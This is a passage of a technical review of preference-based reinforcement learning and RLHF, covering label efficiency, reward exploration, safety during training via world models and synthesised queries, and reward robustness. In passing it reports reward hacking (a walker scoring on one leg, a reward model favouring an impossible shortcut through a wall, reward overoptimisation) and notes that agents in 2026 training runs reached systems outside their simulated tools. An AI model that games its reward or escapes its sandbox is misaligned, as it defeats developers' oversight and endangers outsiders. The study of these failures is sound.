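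On eight simulated tasks, ROVED typically matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It needed about two thirds fewer labels for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. ROVED also trained its small layers on inverse dynamics. Without this target, success rose at first and then fell, because the policy began behaving in ways unlike anything the oracle had judged.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested transfer by initializing the layers for opening a drawer with those for opening a door, and the layers for opening a window with those for closing one. This reduced the number of labels needed by 75% to 90%, with the largest reduction being from 25,000 labels to 2,500.

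These are large reductions in labels on two pairs of closely related tasks. The 2,500 labels cover only the new task, and the transferred layers had already learned from the oracle's answers on the old one. PEBBLE also received no description of the task in words, which would have been a form of human guidance, although one that takes very little effort to write.

With language models, a reward can sometimes transfer without any new labels. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) took reward models trained on preferences in one language and used them to train models or select answers in another, for both summarization and open-ended dialogue. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those the model gave without the reward model, and a reward model from a different language sometimes did better than one from the same language. This works because people want much the same things from a summary in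 Spanish as in English. It helps when a language has few preference labels, but it doesn't show that a reward model would adapt quickly to people who want something different.

### Pretrained vision and its disappointments

Vision models trained on many images are the easiest pretrained encoders to obtain, since anyone can download one. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested whether these encoders help agents that learn a world model. In two leading methods, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, they replaced most of the image encoder with a frozen pretrained one plus a single trainable linear layer. The pretrained encoders included CLIP, DINOv2 and several made for robotics. They tested the agents on ten tasks, from swinging up a pole to plugging in a charger.

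Encoders trained from scratch usually learned as fast as the pretrained ones, and sometimes faster. They also did better on average when the researchers changed the colours, sizes or arrangements of objects after training, where broad pretraining should have helped most. The world models based on pretrained encoders predicted the reward less accurately, which casts doubt on the premise that good general features contain whatever a reward depends on.

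The difference between photographs and simulator images can explain at most part of this result. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* found such a gap for frozen encoders and reported that fine-tuning reduced the problem. But Schneider and colleagues also pretrained encoders on images from the tasks themselves, and these did no better. Those encoders learned to reconstruct images, so they may have kept so much background that a linear layer could not recover the few details that mattered.

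These experiments used programmed rewards over three to five million training steps, which is very different from learning from 50 or 500 human labels. An encoder trained from scratch can perform better with millions of rewards and still perform worse with a few hundred labels, as in the example with 50 and 1,000 features. So the results don't refute the claim about fewer queries, but they are evidence against assuming that a frozen, general-purpose vision model will be enough to support it. Even the narrower finding about changed surroundings is in dispute, since *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite position in its title.

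### Testing transfer

The missing experiment would plot true reward against the number of human labels, with and without pretraining, on several tasks that use the same machine but differ in what people want it to do. Most of the studies above report only two or three label budgets, too few to show whether the two curves cross.

The researchers would pretrain once, on unlabelled data from one robot, and then collect preferences for at least half a dozen tasks. For each task, they would train one reward model from scratch, one on a frozen random encoder, one on the frozen pretrained encoder and one that fine-tunes the pretrained encoder. They would train each model with 50, 100, 200 and so on, up to perhaps 10,000 labels. Some tasks should depend on motion, such as moving fast or smoothly. At least one should depend on something the pretraining target leaves out, such as the expression on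 a bystander's face.

If the claim is right, the pretrained reward models will reach a given level of true reward with several times fewer labels than the from-scratch model on every motion task. If the pretrained encoder lacks features that the bystander task needs, the model with the frozen encoder will level off on that task and the from-scratch model will overtake it. Results from the fine-tuned encoder should show how many labels it takes to learn the missing features.

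The second half of the experiment would change the dynamics, first slightly, with a heavier load or a slippery floor, and then drastically, with a different arm. The researchers would transfer the representation, the world model and the learned reward separately. A slippery floor should make the old world model incorrect without affecting the old reward. If the old representation still reduces the number of labels needed on that floor, the requirement of identical dynamics is too strict. If the saving disappears with a slightly heavier load, almost every real machine would need new pretraining, because loads change and parts wear out.

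The label count for transfer should include the labels used on earlier tasks. Suppose the first task takes 10,000 human labels and each later task takes 2,500, while training from scratch takes 5,000 per task. Transfer then breaks even at the third task and saves labels overall only from the fourth.

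## Exploring which rewards people might have

A household robot carries drinks from the kitchen to the study, either by a short route through the bedroom or a longer one along the hall. It has been in every room many times, so it has no states left to explore. But it has only shown its owner clips of pouring, carrying or parking, and none compared the two routes. The reward model therefore has no data on whether she cares only about speed or also minds a robot rolling past her bed while she sleeps.

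Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and that, whichever is true, the route she likes better has a reward 2 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks that route 88% of the time. If she is asked to compare the routes and chooses the hall, the probability that she minds rises from 50% to 88%, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Another hundred trips through the bedroom would not reduce that uncertainty, and neither would a question about pouring. Reward exploration means looking for behaviour that would settle a question like this one, while state exploration means looking for situations the robot hasn't been in.

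Exploring rewards is related to exploring the environment, because a robot can't show a clip of a bedroom it has never entered. But reward exploration doesn't strictly require visiting anything. The method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) creates behaviours by choosing values for a few features, then requests feedback on pairs for which several reward models predict different preferences.

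### Exploring in imagination

The position paper's argument starts from a weakness of ordinary curiosity bonuses. The agent acts, works out afterwards how novel each state was, and trains to return to the most novel ones, such as an attic that a robot has just discovered. By then those states are in its training data and are no longer novel.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided this problem with a method called Plan2Explore:

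1. A world model trains on the camera images collected so far.
2. Five small networks learn to predict the encoding of the next image from the current state and action. The variance of their predictions serves as a measure of novelty.
3. An exploration policy practises inside the world model, with this variance as its reward.
4. The policy acts in the real environment, the new images join the data, and the loop repeats.

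The policy in step 3 can look for states that should be novel when it reaches them, without having to visit them first. Using the variance also addresses the "noisy TV" problem. Given enough data, all five networks predict the average of a random picture, so the variance falls even though none of them can predict the picture itself.

After this exploration, the researchers supplied a reward function and the agent trained a policy for it inside the same world model. On 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore outperformed earlier curiosity methods and almost matched Dreamer, an agent that had received rewards throughout training. These experiments did not use human feedback.

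Kaufmann and colleagues wrote only that "one might expect additional benefits" from exploring possible rewards. The change to the method looks small, since several reward models would replace the five predictors and the policy would seek out imagined behaviour on which those models disagree. However, an agent gets the missing data about an unfamiliar state by reaching it, but learns nothing about the uncertain reward of a behaviour until a person compares that behaviour with another one. The number of queries therefore limits how much any exploration policy can contribute.

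### What people see first

An untrained policy moves at random, so the first clips it produces look much alike and a person's answers about them carry little information. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the agent explore by itself before it asked anything. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. For 10,000 steps, the policy trains on a bonus for spreading out. Each state earns the logarithm of its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far, which pushes up the entropy of the visited states.
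2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recorded experience and asks a teacher which is better. By default it picks pairs for which the predicted preference is close to 50%.
3. Three reward models train on the answers.
4. The system goes back through the agent's entire memory and recomputes the reward of every step.
5. The policy trains on this relabelled memory and collects new experience. At regular intervals the loop returns to step 2.

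Relabelling is needed because the policy learns from old experience as well as new. Suppose the reward model first gave a certain stumble a reward of 0.4, then −0.6 after more queries. Without relabelling, the memory would contain both values for the same behaviour. The baseline, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method called Preference PPO, avoids this conflict by learning only from new experience, so it needs far more experience to learn.

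Step 1 explores states, and its bonus does not depend on what people want. Lee and colleagues tested its contribution on a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 queries and ten runs per variant. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding pretraining made learning faster and the final policy better. They attribute the gains from pretraining to more diverse clips, which would have let the teacher give more useful answers.

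Pretraining also gives the agent a policy that can already move and a memory of experience to reuse, and this experiment doesn't separate those benefits from the benefit of better clips. The reused memory can't be the whole explanation, because when Lee and colleagues added the same pretraining to Preference PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience, it helped on two of three locomotion tasks. To isolate the effect of the clips, they would have had to show the teacher clips from the pretrained policy while training a fresh policy with an empty memory.

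An agent pretrained this way also still has to learn a lot from the preference labels. In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023), PEBBLE reached a return of about 400 on the same four-legged robot with 1,000 queries, compared with about 980 for an agent trained on the true reward.

A program answered the queries in all these comparisons, but Lee and colleagues also acted as human trainers in a few demonstrations. In one, the simulated walker had learned from its programmed reward to get the maximum score while walking on one leg, and the researchers used 200 human queries to teach it to use both. The programmed reward did not favor using both legs over one, and people could express their own preference only once the clips showed different gaits to compare.

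Demonstrations can also make the first clips worth watching. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the policy to imitate human play on nine video games, then trained it on preferences. They used about 1,100 to 6,800 labels, most of them from a program with access to the game score. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and extra labels didn't help them on Hero. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

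This is the best evidence that labels can't always make up for poor exploration. If the character never gets past the first obstacle, no clip shows what lies beyond it, so a person can't express a preference about it. But this supports self-supervised pretraining only indirectly, because demonstrations are a form of human guidance. The demonstrations also stayed in the agent's memory, and training kept pushing the policy towards the expert's actions, so they provided more than a starting point.

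On the games where demonstrations helped, using only a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve results significantly. On Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the human expert, who played worse than the trained agents in every condition. A starting policy steers exploration towards what it already does, which is a disadvantage if a different behaviour would be better.

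### Rewarding disagreement

Once the agent has varied experience, the system still has to decide which parts to ask people about. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of choosing on the four-legged robot, all with the same pretraining. Coverage-based selection picks pairs of clips spread as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour. Uncertainty-based selection picks pairs on which the reward models disagree, or for which the predicted preference is near 50%. Uncertainty-based selection beat random choice but coverage-based selection did not, so showing people a wide range of clips was less useful than asking about those where the reward models were uncertain.

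This advantage depends on the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found no such gain on the simpler walker and cheetah tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found none on Atari.

An average predicted preference near 50% can mean that the reward models all rate the clips about equally or that their predictions differ widely. If three models all predict 50%, another answer from the teacher will be mostly noise. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, at least two of them are wrong, so another answer is useful. Noise matters here because B-Pref also simulated imperfect teachers, and PEBBLE often did poorly with those that gave wrong answers, including one that did so 10% of the time.

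Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement to change what the agent does, as well as what it asks about. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and pays the policy

mean predicted reward + β · standard deviation of the predictions

If the three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one action and 0.5 each for another, both actions have a mean predicted reward of 0.5. The first has a standard deviation of 0.3, so with RUNE's starting value of β = 0.05 it gets a bonus of 0.015. β shrinks as training goes on. At any single step, the bonus therefore changes which action ranks higher only when their predicted rewards are nearly equal.

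Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks and compared it with three bonuses for unfamiliar states. All four made learning faster, and RUNE helped most. With fewer labels, RUNE usually raised the final success rate too, although the runs varied a lot. On the door-closing task with 500 labels, the average success rate over five runs rose from 0.8 to 1.0. The standard deviation without RUNE was 0.4, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

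They also measured how far the learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. On the door-opening task, the reward learned with RUNE was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's and converged faster. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring reward exploration directly. However, they compared the rewards on states reached by random movements. A randomly moving arm probably rarely opens a door, so the comparison may largely miss the states where the reward matters most.

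RUNE's agents all used PEBBLE's pretraining, so these results don't show whether pretraining helps reward exploration. A pretrained encoder could even hinder it. The disagreement between RUNE's reward models comes partly from their different random starting weights. Three reward models built on one pretrained encoder would start out more alike, and might predict similar rewards for behaviour missing from their training data.

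The same weakness appears when the features are fixed and the uncertainty has a formula. Let v be the difference between the features of two clips, and let Σ be the sum of vvᵀ over all the pairs people have compared, plus the identity matrix. A standard measure of uncertainty about which clip is better is

√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Suppose the household robot represents each route by two features, its length and whether it passes someone asleep. After 100 comparisons between routes that differ only by one unit of length, the uncertainty is 0.10 for another such pair and 1.0 for a pair that differs only in passing the sleeper. An exploration policy that seeks high uncertainty would immediately ask someone to compare the second pair. A good pretrained representation makes this calculation possible from raw camera images. But if the representation lacks the second feature, it can distinguish the two routes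 only by length, and the formula gives a low uncertainty even though nobody has been asked about passing the sleeper.

### Reward uncertainty inside a world model

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the position paper's conjecture. Its agent learns a world model, several reward models and several value functions, which estimate the reward after a plan ends. At each step, the agent simulates many action sequences and scores them by predicted reward plus separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, then replans. It also favors asking about clips with high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty.

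On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. The average covers all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy. Without either its bonuses or its special choice of queries, UBP2 averaged 62.6%. Exploration therefore helped, but the reward bonus contributed little of the gain. The table shows the average success rate with and without the reward bonus, depending on which other bonuses were active.

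| Other bonuses active | Without reward bonus | With reward bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dynamics and value | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| Dynamics only | 70.8 | 74.3 |
| Value only | 72.5 | 69.8 |

The reward bonus raised the score by 0.6 points in the full system and by 3.5 without the value bonus, but lowered it by 2.7 without the dynamics bonus. Each variant had five runs, and the standard errors on single tasks were often above 10 points, so all three effects could be noise.

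This result is disappointing for the conjecture but does not refute it, for two reasons. First, each value function learns from the predictions of its own reward model, so disagreement about the reward also leads to disagreement about the value and still has some influence after the reward bonus is removed. Second, reward uncertainty also helps select the queries, and the average fell from 76.1% to 69.3% when the researchers switched that selection off. Reward uncertainty may be more useful for choosing queries than for guiding exploration, although the selection also favours clips with a high predicted reward, which could account for part of the fall.

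UBP2 tests exploration in imagination but not pretraining, because it learns its world model from scratch during the task. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes an earlier system, MoP-RL, which pretrained its dynamics model and used it to generate queries without acting in the environment. But Nabail and colleagues liken MoP-RL to the version of their own system without exploration bonuses. Neither system combines a pretrained world model with a bonus for reward uncertainty, the combination Kaufmann and colleagues had in mind.

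### The base model as explorer

A language model explores by sampling answers, and at the start of RLHF its pretraining largely determines which answers it samples. If the policy writes a good answer with probability p, it needs 1/p samples on average to produce one. When p is 0.001, that is 1,000 samples, and there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 contain no good answer. People see far fewer answers than the policy can write. If they compare 5,000 random pairs of answers when p is 0.001, they will see about ten good ones. If p is one in a million, they have only a 1% chance of seeing any.

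Modest improvements in pretraining can greatly increase how often a base model produces a good answer. Suppose a good answer needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time produces a good answer once in 1,024 samples, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time does so about once in nine.

The KL-regularised objective doesn't remove this limit. Suppose β = 0.1, a good answer has a reward 2 points higher than the alternatives, and its probability under the reference policy is one in a million. The optimal policy would write the good answer 99.8% of the time. But a run that samples 100,000 answers to that prompt from the reference policy has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once, and until then nothing in the training data favours it. In practice the policy changes as it trains, so it may reach the good answer through intermediate answers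 that each earn a little more reward. The waiting time of 1/p is most realistic when partial success earns nothing. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) examines how the computation needed for exploration depends on the base model.

Coverage is the probability that the starting policy gives to good behaviour. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of pretraining quality, can be a poor guide to it. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. Suppose one base model gives the good answer a probability of 10% on every prompt, while another gives it 50% on nine prompts out of ten and one in a million on the tenth. Counting only the good answers, the second model has the lower loss, 2.0 against 2.3. Yet with 100 samples per prompt, the first model produces a good answer on practically every prompt, while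 the second almost never produces one on a tenth of them.

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities its base model lacks or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The answer can depend on how many attempts a test allows. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of eight problems and never solves two others. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on six of the ten and never solves the other four. Training then raises the average number solved from 0.8 to 5.4 with one attempt per problem, but lowers it from about 8 to 6 with 100 attempts.

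The opposite result, in which the trained model solves a problem that the base model never did, is also hard to interpret. If the base model fails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could be zero or one in 10,000, and 1,000 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish the two. If the chance is one in 10,000, training could have found the solution by sampling more.

The dispute concerns rewards that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, so the system can score thousands of attempts. In RLHF a person can judge only a few, and the reward is uncertain. If a policy comes to produce only the answers its reward model already favours, it will stop producing the answers that might have exposed an error in that model. Sampling an answer still costs much less than labelling one, so one remedy is to sample 1,000 answers and ask a person about the two on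 which several reward models disagree most. This works only if the good answer is among the 1,000 and the reward models disagree about it.

### Separating reward exploration from state exploration

A test of the claim would give each agent 500 queries, vary the pretraining, and separately track the states visited and the uncertainty about the reward. The first version could use a simulated house with a programmed owner who has a dozen preferences, some about motion and some about people. Some agents would start from scratch, some with a pretrained encoder and some with a pretrained world model. Within each group, a third of the agents would get a bonus for novel states, a third a bonus for reward uncertainty and a third no bonus.

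To measure what the reward models have left to learn, the researchers should script pairs of behaviours that isolate each preference, such as the two routes to the study, and keep these pairs out of training. After every 50 queries, they would measure each reward model's loss, in bits, when predicting the owner's choices on these pairs. A model that always gives each option a 50% chance scores 1 bit per pair, and a model that is confidently wrong scores above 1. For an owner who picks her preferred route 88% of the time, even a perfect model scores 0.53. Disagreement among the reward models would be a bad measure because a shared pretrained encoder can lower it without the models learning anything.

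If the conjecture is right, agents with a pretrained world model and a reward-uncertainty bonus will approach 0.53 with the fewest queries and stay ahead of other agents that have visited as many states. If their lead disappears when the number of visited states is equal, pretraining helped them explore the house but not the owner's preferences. If they do well on motion but stay near 1 bit on the sleeping owner, the representation probably omits her.

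For language models, the researchers would test base models with different pretraining, give each the same number of human comparisons, and count distinct kinds of answer instead of states. They would also have to record how many answers each system sampled before choosing which to show people, because sampling more answers can partly make up for a base model's poor coverage.

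## Safety while the system is learning

Safety during training concerns the harm a system does before it is deployed. The simplest measure is the number of real unsafe events, such as falls and collisions, weighted by severity. This doesn't measure how safely the system behaves after training, since a robot could break 900 cups while learning and none afterward, or break its first cup only once it is in use.

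Unsafe events can happen while collecting pretraining data, generating behaviour for people to judge, or training the policy. With a pretrained world model, the last two stages can use the model's predictions instead of real-world interaction. The world model's training data must still come from the real world, and some published counts of unsafe events leave out those that happen while collecting it.

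### Two arguments for imagination

Kaufmann and colleagues make two arguments, the first of which is about queries. If people judge only recordings of real behaviour, the system has to do something dangerous, such as driving a car onto the pavement, before they can say that they don't want it. A world model can instead generate a clip of the behaviour for them to judge, called a synthesised query. This works only if the world model predicts dangerous situations accurately, people can tell what is happening in the clip, and their judgment of it is also right for the real situation.

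The other argument is that a world model allows two policies, a bold one that explores inside the model and a cautious one that gathers data in the real environment. Kaufmann and colleagues cite no experiment for this. Plan2Explore trained its exploration policy inside a world model but then ran it in the real environment, which a safety-minded design would avoid.

The two arguments conflict because the world model learns less about danger when the real policy is more cautious, which makes its predictions about the bold policy less reliable. Before it gathers any data, the cautious policy also needs information about what to avoid.

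### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method that asks only about imagined behaviour. They called it ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A world model first learns from recordings of an agent acting at random. The system then searches for an imagined sequence of states and actions, τ, that maximises

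J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J measures how useful it would be to have τ labelled, p is the probability that the world model gives to τ, and λ sets how realistic τ has to be. There are four versions of J, and each produces its own queries:

- **Uncertainty:** J is the disagreement among several reward models, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- **High reward:** J is the predicted reward. If the reward models overrate some behaviour, the user sees it and can correct them before deployment.
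- **Low reward:** J is the predicted reward with its sign reversed. This produces imagined accidents, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
- **Novelty:** J is the distance from behaviour the user has already labelled.

The user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward models learn to predict these labels, and the reward of a step is the average value of its possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In one task, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. A step with a 15% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being unsafe has a reward of 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the agent would prefer a neutral step. Once the user is satisfied with the reward models, the agent plans its actions using the world model and the learned reward.

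That task used a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner next to it during the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with agents that could get feedback only on places they had reached. Those agents had learned nothing about the trap, and 75% of their test runs ended in it.

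This result shows that labels on unvisited places can prevent accidents, but the experiment assumed a perfect world model. Reddy and colleagues hand-coded the map's dynamics and simulated the user. Queries could also move the agent anywhere on the map in a single step, which the real dynamics don't allow, and ReQueST needed such queries to learn about the trap. Labelling random positions also trained the reward model, though more slowly, so much of the benefit came from being able to label any position.

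In a car-racing game with camera images, the system had to learn the world model. The search produced incomprehensible clips until the researchers started each one from a real state and made it follow the world model's predictions. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt the results most, because the car rarely left the road unless the system looked for ways to make it do so.

On the map, ReQueST's learned reward still worked well when the starting position changed. When the agent started in its usual corner, ReQueST did no better than the agents that learned from real experience. In a similar test, classifiers had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than an ordinary method that saw only 5 to 9 in training, but ReQueST's image generator had trained on all ten digits. In the racing game, training and test started in the same way, but ReQueST still beat agents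 that could ask for feedback only on their real driving, mostly because those agents' clips varied little and rarely showed anything unsafe. None of these tests changed the environment's dynamics.

### The same method with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST in a simulated 3D arena with a first-person view. The agent had to eat three apples without falling off the edge of the arena, and one apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to collect data for the world model, with instructions to go everywhere but not fall off. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching 700 clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random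 actions, and the other 200 came from searches for clips with high or low predicted reward.

The baseline was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained in the arena itself on the true reward. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes contractors made while gathering data for the world model.

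The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The agents didn't end up equally good. ReQueST ate two apples on average, and the ordinary agent ate all three. If the researchers had stopped the ordinary agent when it could eat two, it would have fallen fewer times.
- A fall cost the ordinary agent one point, the same as it earned for an apple. Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of five and ten points, but the agent then failed to learn the task.
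- ReQueST had 160 hours of exploration by people who already knew how not to fall, and the ordinary agent had none. An agent that simply imitated the contractors might also have fallen rarely, but the researchers didn't test one.
- The researchers chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agents did in the arena. Falls in those trial runs are not in the count, and as they point out, nobody could tune a real machine this way.

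In a second version of the arena, the ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and touching either block counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

### Learning about danger without data from it

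If a world model needs accidents in its data to predict them, pretraining only moves the harm to an earlier stage. The best evidence against this concern comes from a further experiment by Rahtz and colleagues. They removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen off or touched a block, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new human feedback on its clips, and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before.

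This probably worked because people can see an edge before the agent falls over it. The contractors were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so it could learn to keep its distance without knowing what a fall looks like. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Nothing looks wrong until the gripper opens, and then it is too late. They suggest letting the robot drop plastic cups, in the hope that the world model generalises to porcelain.

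Another reply is that a company with recordings of past crashes can train on them without causing another. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a similar idea in mind in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, when they trained a world model for the car-racing game on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove inside the world model for five minutes, going off the road on purpose, and answered 500 queries about pairs of clips from those imagined drives. The person said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's and took far less time to make. ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing for each clip, or about four hours for its safest model.

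The researchers report zero unsafe steps during training, compared with about 50,000 steps on the grass for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. But their count excludes the 600 recordings they made themselves, in which they sometimes drove badly on purpose to imitate past failures. The recordings contain 600,000 steps, so if one in twelve was on the grass, the two totals would be equal. The real share may well be lower, but a count that excludes data collection does not show that training was harmless. The agents also differed in skill, with the ordinary one scoring about 2,800 and one version of the new system about 2,100.

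Both studies resemble the two-policy idea, with people in place of the cautious policy. In the arena study, contractors explored carefully while the system searched for disasters in imagined scenarios. In the racing study, people drove mostly well in the real game and recklessly in the imagined one. Neither study trained a cautious policy to gather the real data, so this half of the idea remains untested.

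Reddy and colleagues offer a third reply, which is to accept some harm during data collection and spread it over many later tasks. The same world model can serve any number of tasks, so 300 unsafe events average 10 per task over 30 tasks. This works only while the environment's dynamics stay the same.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses human judgment to correct the world model itself. A labeller compares two clips generated by the world model and chooses the more physically realistic one. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces each clip's reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to it. This makes the realistic clip more probable. The labeller mostly judges situations in which several copies of the world model make different predictions, since errors are most likely there.

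In small simulated mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of moves that the world model predicted correctly from 84% to 97% in the smallest maze and from 88% to 95% in the largest. A world model trained on labels alone needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 real moves. The labels came from a program that knew the correct outcomes. People can easily spot a character walking through a wall, but few could say whether a car would skid on a given bend. The researchers aim to correct only obvious errors, so the method may remove absurd predictions and leave plausible ones that are wrong.

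### Judging imagined behaviour

People seem to agree about danger when they can see what is happening in an imagined clip. Kazantzidis and colleagues had two people answer the same 600 queries. The two disagreed on only 6 (2%) of the 293 queries that both answered and in which at least one clip showed the car in an unsafe state. When both clips were safe and they only had to choose the better one, they disagreed on 22 of 97 (23%). The low disagreement about danger is encouraging because those answers mattered most. The system performed well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but it broke down when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

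Both people also skipped 172 of the 600 queries, partly because some of the world model's output made no sense. Adding potholes and other cars to the game led to more of these errors and more skipping. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of existence and whole scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a score of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, the same score as for looking at a blank wall. If a world model is blurriest where it has the least data, and that includes accidents, some accidents will get a neutral score of 0.

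The question people are asked also matters. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches the end of a maze sooner by passing through a wall. If people are asked which clip shows the task done better, they may well choose the one with this agent, and the reward model will learn to favour an impossible shortcut. They would reject that clip if asked which is more realistic.

A clear, realistic clip from a world model can still lead a person to label dangerous behaviour as safe. At 50 km/h, a car needs roughly 15 metres to brake on a dry road and roughly 100 on ice. Suppose a world model trained only on dry roads generates a clip of a car on an icy street, braking 30 metres before a crossing. The clip shows the car stopping in time, so the person labels it safe, but a real car would not stop before the crossing. Asking more people wouldn't help, because they would see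 the same inaccurate clip.

The racing results don't rule out this kind of error, because danger there could mostly be recognised by colour. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings from 600 to 25, the world model could barely reproduce a bend, but the car still drove fairly well and mostly stayed on the road. It had apparently learned to stay on grey and avoid green, which takes little knowledge of how cars move. With only 10 recordings, it could hardly drive.

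Tests on altered versions of the game after training support the same conclusion. The car still drove acceptably when the researchers reversed the direction of the track, widened the road, or changed the colour of either the road or the grass. It did much worse when they changed both colours at once. The learned reward therefore worked as long as either the road or the grass kept its original colour. The evidence that it works at all is also thin, since each test lasted only ten episodes. With the second person's answers, the car never touched the grass in ten episodes, but a car that leaves the road in a quarter of its episodes would still have a 6% chance of staying on it for all ten.

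### Language models and tools

Most of this is unnecessary with a language model. If the model writes a dangerous instruction or a cruel reply during training, a person can judge the text before anyone acts on it. Labellers may have to read unpleasant things, but the text itself does not cause physical accidents.

An agent that trains with tools can send an email or delete a file before anyone has judged the decision. Developers can instead give it simulated tools, for which a program or another language model makes up the results. Like a world model, a simulated tool stands in for the real environment, and it can fail in the same way. If it always returns "permission denied" for a command that would work on a real computer, the agent may learn that trying the command does no harm. Simulation also protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach systems outside it, and in 2026 agents in training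 runs reached such systems.

### Counting every accident

To test the claim, researchers would have to train each system to the same final performance and count every real unsafe event along the way. They could start with the 3D arena, which would be a good first test, and set a target of two apples per episode. One group of agents would learn from human feedback on their own real behaviour, with no pretraining. A second would first imitate the contractors' recordings. A third would pretrain a world model on the same recordings and learn from synthesised queries, and a fourth would do the same using only the recordings without falls. All four would get the same number of human judgments. The count of unsafe events would include falls by contractors and in any trial runs used to choose settings.

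The comparison between imitation and the world model matters most, because both start from the same human experience. If the agents with a world model reach two apples with fewer falls in total, the world model has made learning safer, but if the two groups fall equally often, the benefit came from how carefully the contractors acted.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a danger people can't see, such as a slippery patch of floor that looks normal. If agents trained only on the safe recordings do well near the edge but slide on the patch, safe recordings are enough only for visible dangers. The world model would then need recordings of real slides, and those would go into the count as well.

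The experiment would have to be very large to measure serious accidents. If no accident happens in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that a method causes fewer than one serious accident in 100,000 episodes would take about 300,000 accident-free episodes, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible with a real car.

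## Whether the learned reward holds on unfamiliar inputs

Robustness here means that the learned reward keeps agreeing with human judgment under distribution shift. A car can get through training without an accident and still have learned a reward that fails at night. If passengers judged only daytime clips, their answers don't show how they would rate the same manoeuvre in the dark. Researchers can measure robustness by collecting new human choices on the unfamiliar inputs and checking what share of them the reward model predicts. A reward model that predicts 75% of choices on familiar pairs and 72% on unfamiliar ones is more robust than one that drops from 80% to 60%, although it is less accurate on familiar pairs.

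Some changes in input, such as nightfall, occur regardless of the reward model's errors. Reward overoptimisation is a harsher test because training steers the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### What the labels leave undecided

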